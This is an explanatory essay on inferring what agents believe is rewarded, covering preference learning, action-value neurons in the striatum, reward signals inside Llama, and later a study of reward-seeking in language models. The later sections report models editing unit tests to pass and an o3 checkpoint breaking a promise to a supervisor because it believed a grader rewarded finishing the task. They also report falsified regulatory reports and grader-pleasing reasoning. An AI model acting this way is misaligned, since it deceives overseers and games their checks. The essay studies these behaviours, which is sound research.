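The café example shows how weak the grounds for overruling someone can be. An assistant that steered the walker away from doughnuts would go against two of the walker's three choices, with a 41 percent chance, by its own model, of being wrong about what the walker preferred. It would also put what the walker wanted when planning the walk ahead of what they wanted at the shop door. Evans and colleagues count the value without discounting as the real preference, but that is a judgement about which of the walker's wishes matter, and the walks can't confirm it.

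Ratings can be misread in the same way. An evaluator may give a low rating to a log that leaves out a step because they want a record of what the system did. A developer who assumes the evaluator only suspected that the system had skipped the step will conclude that leaving it out of the log is fine.

Some choices that look like errors are deliberate trade-offs. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics whenever the chance of infection is above 20 percent treats a missed infection as four times as bad as an unnecessary prescription. Most of the prescriptions near that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, but an assistant that tried to prevent them would override the doctor's priorities. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that such preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain.

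The person's experience is a partial check, because early errors usually shrink as people see more evidence. A viewer who has seen ninety thrillers and still refuses them probably doesn't like them much, so an assistant should rely less on false beliefs to explain the choices of more experienced people. This doesn't help with someone who has always refused to watch thrillers.

An assistant that suspects a person holds a false belief can also give them a chance to correct it. It could occasionally suggest a thriller and let the viewer decide whether to watch, since a bad suggestion would waste at most an evening. But the choice of thriller matters, because offering only the three best could leave the viewer with a new false belief, that thrillers are better than they are. Dandekar and colleagues draw a similar distinction between truthful calibration, which shows people a representative sample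 of how a system behaves, and manipulation, which shows them a selection designed to change their ratings.

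## Can an agent's estimate of reward be read from inside it?

An assistant that watches a viewer refuse thrillers has only the refusals as evidence. But a neuroscientist can record an animal's brain while it learns, and an engineer can read every number inside a language model. If the agent stores an estimate of reward, these measurements might show it directly. In practice, researchers still need many of the assumptions used to infer beliefs from choices, because they must have some idea of what the estimate is before they can look for it.

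Evidence that an internal signal carries the estimate comes at three levels. First, the signal correlates with the estimate more closely than chance would produce. Second, researchers can decode the estimate from internal activity, using a formula that also works on data they did not fit it to. Third, when researchers alter the signal, the agent's behaviour changes as it should if the agent were using it. A car's speedometer passes the first two tests but fails the third, because moving the needle doesn't change the car's speed.

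### Reconstructing an estimate for each trial

Neuroscientists usually know something that the observers of transplant clinicians did not, because they deliver the rewards themselves. They assume a learning rule, most simply

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward the agent expected. Suppose a lever delivers a reward on 60 percent of trials, and an animal with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with an estimate of 0.

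| Trial | Reward | Prediction error | Estimate afterwards | True reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.75 | 0.625 | 0.6 |

The estimate ends up close to the true rate by luck. The next trial will move it to 0.81 or 0.31, while the true rate stays the same.

Researchers can't observe the animal's learning rate, so they estimate it from the animal's choices. With a learning rate of 0.1, the same rewards would give estimates of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.18. Suppose the animal also has a second lever, which it has never tried and rates at 0, and makes softmax choices with a consistency of 2.5. It will then choose the first lever again with probability 0.83 if its learning rate is 0.5, and 0.61 if it is 0.1. Researchers do this calculation for every recorded choice and keep the learning rate and consistency that make the whole sequence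 most probable. Kour and Morris (2019) explain in *Estimating Attentional Set-Shifting Dynamics in Varying Contextual Bandits* that if the fitted model predicts the animal's choices well, researchers use its estimates as a proxy for the animal's hidden ones and compare them with brain activity.

A good fit doesn't rule out other learning rules. Zhu and Boedecker (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problem for Multi-armed Bandits via Convex Optimization*, describe a common variant in which the animal gradually forgets the options it doesn't choose. If the animal tries the second lever on trial 4, the rule above keeps the estimate for the first lever at 0.625, but the forgetting rule halves it to 0.31. Zhu and Boedecker also warn that the usual fitting methods can settle on poor parameter values, depending on where the search starts.

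### Value signals in the monkey striatum

The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, is an obvious place to look for such estimates. According to *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026), it receives dense connections from dopamine neurons, which fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse. Their firing therefore resembles the prediction error in the rule above.

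In *Representation of Action-Specific Reward Values in the Striatum* (2005), Samejima and colleagues recorded striatal neurons in two monkeys that chose whether to turn a handle left or right. Each turn earned either 0.2 ml or 0.07 ml of water. Each direction's chance of earning the larger amount stayed fixed for a block of 30 to 150 trials and then changed. In a "90-50" block, the chance was 90 percent for a left turn and 50 percent for a right turn. The other blocks were 50-90, 50-10, 10-50 and 50-50.

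This design separates an action's value from the monkey's choice. The monkeys preferred turning left in both the 90-50 and 50-10 blocks, although the value of turning left was 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Their preference reversed between the 90-50 and 10-50 blocks, but the value of turning right stayed at 0.5. A neuron that encodes the value of turning left should therefore fire differently in the 90-50 and 10-50 blocks, and about equally in the 50-10 and 50-90 blocks.

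The researchers recorded 504 neurons and analysed the 142 that were active enough during the second before the monkey moved. Of these, 24 tracked only the value of turning left and 31 only the value of turning right, together 39 percent of the 142. Another 16 tracked the difference between the two values. After the researchers excluded neurons that were also related to the chosen action or the speed of the response, 43 action-value neurons remained, or 30 percent.

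These counts are based on the actual reward probabilities in each block. Once the monkeys' choices had settled, their estimates should have been close to those probabilities, so the counts can't show whether a neuron followed the estimate or the true reward. The researchers' second analysis is more relevant to that question. They reconstructed the monkeys' estimates trial by trial and showed that these predicted later choices. One neuron, for example, fired less as the estimated value of turning left rose, and its firing had no significant relation to the value of turning right. All of this evidence is correlational, which is the first level.

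### Neurons that drift

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argue that many of these correlations could be accidental. An animal's estimates change slowly as it learns, and a neuron's firing rate may also change slowly for reasons unrelated to the task, such as tiredness or boredom. Two slowly changing quantities often rise or fall together for long stretches by chance. The standard test treats every trial as independent evidence, but a slowly changing neuron fires at nearly the same rate from one trial to the next, so the test greatly overstates the evidence.

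To measure the problem, the researchers simulated a learner choosing between two actions in blocks much like those the monkeys faced. They then compared its estimates with the activity of unrelated neurons. One set of these neurons was simulated, with a firing rate that started at 2.5 spikes a second and took a small random step on each trial, enough to move it by about 1.3 spikes a second over an average session. Other comparisons used real recordings from other experiments. Slightly under 10 percent of unrelated neurons should pass the standard test by chance.

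| Neurons | Related to the learner's estimates? | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated action-value neurons | Yes | 42% |
| Simulated drifting neurons | No | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey | No | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | No | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats learning a different task | No | 43% |

Adding more blocks did not help, and two corrections that earlier researchers had devised for slow drift still let too many unrelated neurons through.

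Their remedy compares each neuron's activity with the animal's estimates from the day of the recording and from other days. A real action-value neuron should match the estimates from its own session better than the others, whereas a drifting neuron should do so only by chance. In simulations, drifting neurons passed this test only as often as expected by chance. The test detected 29 percent of the real action-value neurons, compared with 42 percent for the standard test.

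Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied the test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The share of action-value neurons fell from 32 percent to 3.6 percent, and about 2 percent would pass by chance. The test's loss of sensitivity seems too small to explain the fall. But these recordings came from the lower part of the striatum and a neighbouring structure in rats, whereas Samejima and colleagues had recorded from the upper part in monkeys. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could not reanalyse data from the upper part because the raw recordings were not public.

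### Learners that store no estimate

Their second objection applies even to neurons that are involved in the task. An agent can learn to choose well without estimating rewards, as the one-parameter gradient learner described earlier does. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a similar learner, which makes an action more likely after a reward and less likely after a failure. If it starts with a 0.50 probability of picking A and is rewarded for picking A, that probability rises to 0.52, but the learner stores no estimate of how rewarding A is.

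A researcher can still fit the usual learning rule to this agent's choices and obtain an estimate of each action's reward on every trial. These estimates describe the behaviour fairly well, but they correspond to nothing inside the agent. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to confirm a belief trajectory by looking for it in the brain.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded only this learner's probability of choosing A. That probability rises with the reconstructed value of A and falls with that of B, so each neuron's firing should correlate with both values. But firing is noisy, and in 38 percent of the neurons only one of the two correlations was significant. The standard method would count those as action-value neurons. The left-value neurons in the monkeys were also identified by one significant test result and one non-significant one, and a non-significant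 result is weak evidence that there is no relationship.

A proposed experiment would avoid both problems. On each trial, a coloured cue would show the animal which pair of reward probabilities applies. The cues would come in random order, so the probabilities would not drift. Once the animal had learned what the cues mean, the researchers would test whether a neuron's activity follows both the sum and the difference of the two probabilities. A neuron that encodes only the probability of choosing A should follow just the difference. In simulations, 32 percent of action-value neurons passed this test, compared with 5 percent of choice-probability neurons and 0.2 percent of drifting neurons.

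This test is limited because it uses the true reward probabilities, and only after learning has finished. To see the estimate while it is still wrong, researchers have to go back to reconstructing it.

### The replies

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings in response. The recordings covered 2,613 neurons in eight brain areas, from 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze. They used four tests designed to allow for drift. One was the comparison with other sessions, another compared each neuron's activity with the estimates of simulated rats, and the other two scrambled the timing of each neuron's activity while preserving how quickly or slowly it fluctuated.

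Three of the four tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth test, the comparison with other sessions, found fewer, but still a significant number in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues consider this test too strict for their data. Every session used the same four pairs of reward probabilities, and the better arm always switched sides between blocks, so the estimates from one session often resembled or mirrored those from another. The activity of a real action-value neuron would therefore also match the estimates from other sessions fairly well.

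They also tested the methods on simulated neurons with no relation to value. The standard test's false-positive rate was only a little over 10 percent, when it should have been 5. This makes drift look like a much smaller problem than Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found. However, disturbances in these simulated neurons faded to about a tenth of their size within ten trials, whereas harmful drift lasts for tens of trials. The comparison with other sessions is more persuasive because it uses each neuron's real activity and needs no model of how neurons drift.

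The reply is weaker on the second objection. Shin and colleagues found that most action-value neurons also followed the sum of the two values, the difference, or both. In any one area, at most 23 percent followed an action value alone. They conclude that neurons carry mixtures of these quantities. Reviewers whose comments were published with *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* found the manuscript convincing about drift but less so about correlated variables. The evidence therefore supports the claim that many neurons correlate with something closely related to value, but it doesn't settle whether the brain stores a separate estimate for each action.

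*VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025) reports a more recent experiment, which recorded 5,109 striatal neurons in eight mice. Stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to create action-value signals in some of the striatal neurons. This is good evidence about where the signals come from, but the researchers still identified them by matching neural activity to a fitted learning rule. Reaching the third level would require changing the value signals themselves and showing that the mice's choices change as a result.

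### Inside a language model

Researchers can alter signals much more precisely in an artificial network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for reward estimates in Llama 3 70B, an open language model from 2024 trained to predict text. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout the experiment, so any learning took place in context, from a record of earlier attempts in the prompt.

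In the first task, the model chose left or right twice per episode. The first choice led to one of two states and earned nothing, and the second earned points. To learn which first choice is better, an agent has to pass value backwards from the second. Temporal difference learning does this with a broader prediction error:

prediction error = reward + 0.99 × (best estimate in the next state) − old estimate

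Suppose the agent rates going left at 4, and going left leads to a state where it estimates its best option is worth 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, the prediction error is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, so its estimate for going left rises even though it has not yet received any points. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks of the type used in language models can learn methods of this kind.

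Llama did much better than chance over 100 runs of 30 episodes, and often found the best choices. Demircan and colleagues fitted learning rules to its choices, as neuroscientists do with animals. A rule that looked ahead to the second choice predicted Llama's choices better than one that used only immediate rewards, with a total log loss of 2,729 compared with 2,864.

The researchers then searched the model's internal activity for the fitted rule's estimates and prediction errors. Each of Llama's 80 layers passes on a list of 8,192 numbers, and a single number usually contributes to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one for each layer and compared every feature with the rule's estimates and errors.

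Some features tracked the estimates and others tracked the prediction errors. The best match for the prediction error was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58. It also jumped when the researchers changed the rewards partway through a run, as a prediction error should. This is evidence that the model has some kind of estimate, since an outcome can be surprising only if the model expected something else.

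A feature with a correlation of 0.58 is still far from a precise measure of the prediction error. Using it to guess the error would reduce the typical mistake by only about 19 percent compared with always guessing the average. The researchers also picked this feature because it was the best match across all 80 layers, and such a search will turn up some correlation even among unrelated features.

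The interventions are more convincing. When the researchers set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned significantly fewer points and its choices looked less like those of the fitted rule. Removing the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the prediction error did not have this effect on its choices. Multiplying the prediction-error feature by −10 weakened the signals for both estimates and errors in later layers. The study reaches the third level for the prediction error. However, disrupting a process shows that it matters but is weaker evidence of what it computes. The case would be even stronger if the researchers had raised the estimate for one option and Llama had then chosen that option more often, by about the amount the softmax rule predicts.

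In the second task, Llama read the moves and rewards of a separate program that was learning to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, and predicted the program's next move. It predicted better with the real rewards than when the researchers replaced them with random ones. Features in several layers correlated at 0.75 or more with the program's prediction errors. Removing four of these features made Llama's predictions much worse, while removing four control features barely affected them. The features track how another agent's estimates change, but a researcher who found them without knowing the task could easily mistake them for signs of what Llama itself was pursuing.

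A simpler strategy, repeating whatever had worked in the most successful episode so far, explained Llama's predictions on the small grid about equally well. On a seven-by-seven grid with a new starting point each time, that strategy did no better than chance, but Llama still learned to predict the program's moves.

The third task had no rewards. Llama predicted the next word in a sequence produced by a random walk around a hidden network. Its internal features again matched the errors of a temporal difference method, this time one that learns which words tend to follow which. Removing the best-matching feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 percent; the highest possible accuracy was 25 percent. A feature that behaves like a prediction error may therefore have nothing to do with reward.

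This task also provides the study's clearest example of decoding. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise from Llama's activity which words linked one cluster of the network to another, and it worked on runs it had not seen. They did not do the same for estimates of reward, so the evidence for those is at the first and third levels but not the second. Researchers can therefore show that a signal matters without being able to read it accurately.

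Most of the findings also held in two other language models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, although both were worse at the first task. But Demircan and colleagues trained a separate set of autoencoders for each task, and point out that these can't identify reward estimates across tasks. They also had to know the rewards and fit a learning rule before they could tell which features to look for. The rewards were points in a game described in the prompt, which may have little to do with what a model learned to expect from a grader during training.

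## Do trained language models act on what they believe is rewarded?

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader scores each output and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader might be a model of people's preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works.

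"What the model is optimising" can then mean three things. For a coding model, they might be:

- the objective its developers intend: code that does what the user needs
- the reward that training gives: one point if the code passes every unit test
- the reward that the model believes the grader gives: a point for passing the tests, and perhaps another for a certain style of code

The true reward is the one that training gives, because it produces the model's scores. If the grader is flawed, a language model that perfectly optimised the true reward would do things its developers did not want.

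Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, show how far the given reward can differ from the intended one. They trained two small models to do a task and then grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, earned almost the maximum reward of 1 on news summaries, while an outside measure of their quality stayed at about 0.05. When the outside measure was the reward, quality reached about 0.20.

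The incentive explains only part of why the models overrated their summaries. They overrated them by 0.92 when the grades affected the reward, and still by about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on it.

The same training could produce the same grades in a model with no belief about reward, so the grades don't show that the models had worked out that high grades bring reward.

### Scoring well without a belief about reward

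In a bandit learner, the true reward can affect a choice only by first changing the learner's belief. Reinforcement learning can change a language model's behaviour without changing its beliefs about reward. The algorithm that Africa and Ting used compares each reward, which is the grade the model gives itself, with a running average of recent ones. If the average is 0.6, a grade of 1 makes that output more likely, with a strength of 0.4, and a grade of 0.2 makes it less likely, with the same strength. After many rounds the model writes high grades, whether or not it stores anything about what a grade does. It could be like Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulated learner, which stored no estimate of reward.

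A model can reliably get high reward without reasoning about how it is scored or having any internal concept of reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, credit this general point to Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). They give the example of a program that played a boat-racing game and learned to circle forever, crashing into targets for points, instead of finishing the race. It exploited a flaw in its reward, but nothing suggests that it had any idea of a grader. At the extreme, according to *Physics of RL*, a model could memorise a good action for every training environment.

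A bandit learner changes its beliefs about reward only when it receives a reward, but a language model may also form beliefs about its grader from its training text, some of which describes how companies train and test such models. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the model may or may not act on them.

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and is guided by its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Their term "grader" also covers the tests that developers run after training and the monitoring of deployed models. A model can be reward-seeking in one setting and not in another. For example, it might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but think about graders when a coding task resembles those in its training.

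### Why ordinary behaviour can't show the difference

Suppose one model does what its developers intend and another does whatever it thinks the grader rewards. If both believe that the developers want honest reports and that the grader rewards them, both will write honest reports and get the same scores, so training will not favour either. They will behave differently only if they believe that the developers want one thing and the grader rewards another.

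A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is acting on what it believes will be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues describe a version of OpenAI's o3 that was asked for an odd number but was also given data showing that a grader would reward an even one. The model explicitly set aside the request to satisfy the grader. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of runs and took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

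Written reasoning is an incomplete guide, since more of these runs ended in such an action than included the reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

One way to test this is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it, but capable models tend to recognise this as a test. One model identified the stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Another chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward that choice, so a researcher who looked only at the choice would have mistaken it for loyalty to users.

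### Changing the belief instead of the prompt

Højmark and colleagues therefore change what the model believes before the test begins. They use synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented documents written as though a claim were true. The model learns the claim much as it learns facts from ordinary text, so the prompt doesn't have to mention it. They cite Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that models apply such claims to indirectly related tasks and maintain them under hostile questioning.

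Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had already used the technique for a closely related purpose in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. As Højmark and colleagues summarise that work, Marks and colleagues instilled beliefs about what reward models prefer and showed that the models then behaved accordingly. (A reward model is a grader that is itself a trained model.)

Changing only a model's belief about what its grader rewards can give an ambiguous result. If a model learns that its grader rewards Python list comprehensions, which build lists more compactly than for-loops, it may start writing them to please the grader. But it may also have inferred that users like them, and be writing them for the users' sake.

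In early trials, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

To prevent this, the final method puts the grader in direct conflict with someone else. It works as follows:

1. The researchers describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions, and another in which users prefer for-loops.
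2. A language model turns each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and training manuals.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model under study on both sets of documents.
4. They train a second copy on the reverse, with a grader that rewards for-loops and users who prefer comprehensions.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

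The two copies learn about the same grader and users from documents matched in number and length, with only the preferences swapped. The documents describe what the grader and the users prefer but never show an AI model acting on these preferences, because the copies might then just imitate the example.

The researchers repeated this with two other style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and one between two ways of handling errors. They chose features with no right answer so that the model would have little other reason to prefer one side. They pitted the grader's preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. European law served as a control because a coding model has little reason to care about it.

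### What the difference measures

The simplest measure is the percentage of tasks in which the first copy uses comprehensions minus the percentage in which the second does. If these are 80 and 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap is in the opponent's favour.

Percentages are awkward when a model does something nearly always or almost never, because the rate has little room to move. Højmark and colleagues therefore mostly use log-odds, where

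log-odds = ln(rate / (1 − rate))

This is the quantity that softmax choice makes proportional to the difference in estimated reward between two options. A simple model shows what the gap captures. Let s be the model's general leaning towards comprehensions, g the pull of the grader's preference and d the pull of the opponent's. Then

first copy's log-odds = s + g − d

second copy's log-odds = s − g + d

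gap = 2 × (g − d)

The model's general leaning cancels out, so a model that tends to use comprehensions anyway doesn't look like a reward-seeker. But the gap shows only how much more the grader's preference matters than the opponent's, so it could be zero because neither preference affects the model or because both affect it equally. Højmark and colleagues also present their results as relative, and acknowledge that something they didn't include, such as OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, might matter more than the grader.

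They first tried the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right aim for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

The method worked less well on the version that pleased users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly over users on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues blame this version's training rather than the measurement, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and other checks showed that this version had learned its aim least well. Their explanation is plausible, and the gap did move towards users compared with the original model. Even so, the result suggests that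 changes in the gap are more reliable than its sign.

### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiments used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of the reasoning model o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of a pair of the four authorities, one of the three matters of style and one of the two directions.

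Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour over each of the other authorities grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gaps between those other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed small. The grader's gap clearly grew on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other three main sets, where the change was uncertain or slightly negative against some authorities.

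Choosing quotation marks to suit a grader is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues ran a further experiment in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership had conflicting standards for honesty. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs, while the leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool, so it could finish the task only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often each copy did this, in about 300 runs per condition.

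| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it had learned that the leadership wanted the opposite. In one run, which the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would probably just run the unit tests, which would fail if it kept its word. It wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then broke the promise.

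In a second test of the same copies, a model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

Chance can't explain a gap of 78 points. With 300 runs, the standard error on a rate of 87 percent is about 2 points. Each figure comes from a single round of document training, and results also vary between rounds. When the researchers repeated one round five times on a smaller model, the final rates of comprehensions ranged from 82 to 86 percent. The five rounds shared most of their documents, so the real variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to produce this gap.

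### Models that learned to cheat

If training that rewards cheating makes a model care more about its grader, the gap should grow. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that gave a reward whenever the unit tests passed, no matter how the model got them to pass. Both learned to edit the tests, which is reward hacking: getting reward without doing the intended task. A model could in principle learn this as a narrow trick without caring about graders in general.

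Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models and to the originals. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the other model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. These averages cover all three opponents but only one matter of style, the choice between comprehensions and for-loops on short programming tasks. The other matters of style showed the same trend.

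The documents didn't mention editing tests, and writing comprehensions doesn't help with cheating, so the larger gap suggests that gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than a trick. Redwood Research had also noticed that this model became reward-seeking faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly, which fits the difference in the gaps. Kimi's smaller figures are harder to interpret because the documents described OpenAI's leadership and grader, and Kimi comes from another company. On the task with the promise, Kimi's gaps were smaller or negative after it had learned to cheat.

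### Did the documents change only the belief?

The experiment supports its conclusion only if the documents changed what the model believed about preferences and nothing else. The broken promises show that they changed something else too. The early checkpoint broke its promise much more often before the document training than either of its copies did afterwards. Learning that the grader rewards task completion at all costs should not have made a reward-seeking model more honest.

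Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty and promises more prominent in the model's reasoning, whichever side the grader took. In the formula above, this would lower the general leaning s in both copies and leave the gap in log-odds unchanged, but it would distort the gap in percentage points. If g − d is 1, the two rates are 73 and 27 percent when s is 0, but 27 and 5 percent when s is −2. The gap in points falls by about half, although g − d is the same. The early and late checkpoints also differ greatly in log-odds, so a general shift towards honesty doesn't seem to explain the result.

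The late checkpoint's rate of broken promises stayed about the same after it learned that the grader rewards task completion. Nearly all of the change came from the copy that learned the opposite. Perhaps the late checkpoint already believed that graders reward finished tasks, so one set of documents added nothing new. Or the documents may have made it more honest in general, while its belief about the grader offset that effect. The published rates are compatible with either explanation.

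The model might also appear to favour the grader only because the documents about the grader were more vivid or easier to believe than those about the leadership. Højmark and colleagues accept that this could explain the gap at any one checkpoint, but argue that it can't explain a change in the gap between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was given the same documents.

That argument is too strong as it stands, because a later checkpoint might be better at remembering and using what it has read. If this doubled the effect of every document, a gap of 1 would become 2, while a gap of 0.1 would become only 0.2. The grader's advantage would then rise and the other gaps would stay small, as they did in o3, without any change in how much the model cares about graders. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and whether later checkpoints reason for longer, which would give them more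 chances to recall the documents. They concluded that none of the alternatives they considered adequately accounts for the rise.

They are more cautious about other assumptions. They didn't broadly compare the models before and after document training to check for side effects. Models often failed to use the new information in more complex tasks, even when they could state it correctly when asked. Future models might also notice that someone has implanted a belief, though a scan of the runs found no clear case of a model doubting the documents.

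The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have made it a reward-seeker, in which case the o3 result doesn't hold for every model. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

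### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A model that trains on thousands of tasks may learn one habit that helps with all of them, such as predicting what the grader is likely to check, more easily than it learns each task separately. *Physics of RL* describes this idea mathematically. It assumes that each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't, and that the model can get better at both approaches. In this setup, training makes an approach more common when it earns more reward than the other, and the model improves faster at the approach it uses more.

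Training in more environments can help a model learn to reason about graders faster, because practice in one environment can carry over to others. Suppose that practice in one environment improves this reasoning 5 percent as much in each of the others as it does in that one. With 101 environments, the model will improve six times as fast in each as it would with only one, since 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6. Adding environments doesn't speed up the learning of a trick that works in only one of them.

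In simulations, training on more environments could make reward-seeking dominant even if the model seldom reasoned about reward at first. This happened when reasoning about reward gave an average advantage in skill and carried over at least as well as the more direct skills. The rarer that reasoning was at first, the more environments it took, and the relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

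Both conditions are open to doubt. Readers of *Physics of RL* pointed out that habits tied to a particular context may be easier to learn, and that skill at arithmetic also carries over widely without being reward-seeking. The post's model also assumes that getting better at doing a task directly doesn't help with doing the same task by reasoning about reward. The post calls this assumption unrealistic and proposes experiments on language models to measure the advantage in skill and the amount of carry-over.

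Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, addresses the wider question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures on a trait, and tests it on several training setups. The aim is to replace qualitative arguments about which traits training favours with comparable measurements. For reward-seeking, researchers would measure how much each pressure contributes to its rise instead of inferring a cause from the rise alone.

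### Approval as an end or as a means

A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to achieve something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues call these terminal and instrumental reward-seeking. Their method doesn't distinguish between them, because both kinds of model would break the promise when they believe the grader rewards finished tasks.

A model that satisfies graders only to avoid retraining could behave differently from one that values approval for its own sake if the grader had no power over it. The first model would have no further reason to satisfy the grader. It is less clear what the second would do with no grader present, because there would be no one whose approval it could seek. Contrastive documents about what the grader prefers can't distinguish the two models. Documents about whether the grader's scores have consequences might,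 though the model that values approval would also have to believe that a grader is still watching.

Motives other than reward-seeking would produce similar behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning about means and ends, but that several other goals have the same advantages.

A more innocent explanation is that a model might treat the grader's scores as better evidence of what OpenAI really wants than a statement by its leaders, because the grader belongs to OpenAI. Employees sometimes judge a company by what it pays for instead of what it announces. This explanation is hard to support because the leadership's wishes are plain in the documents, and the model that described its own action as deception doesn't seem to have seen it this way. But the gap alone can't rule it out.

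The difference between a model's aim and its beliefs about reward also affects how developers can correct bad behaviour. If they penalise a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, it may learn only that graders penalise broken promises in that kind of task. This would change its belief about reward but not its tendency to act on such beliefs. The model would keep its promises in similar tasks but might still break them where it expected a different grader or no grader.

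Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence for this from Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Training on more varied examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants in each example will score as well as one that shares the developers' aims.
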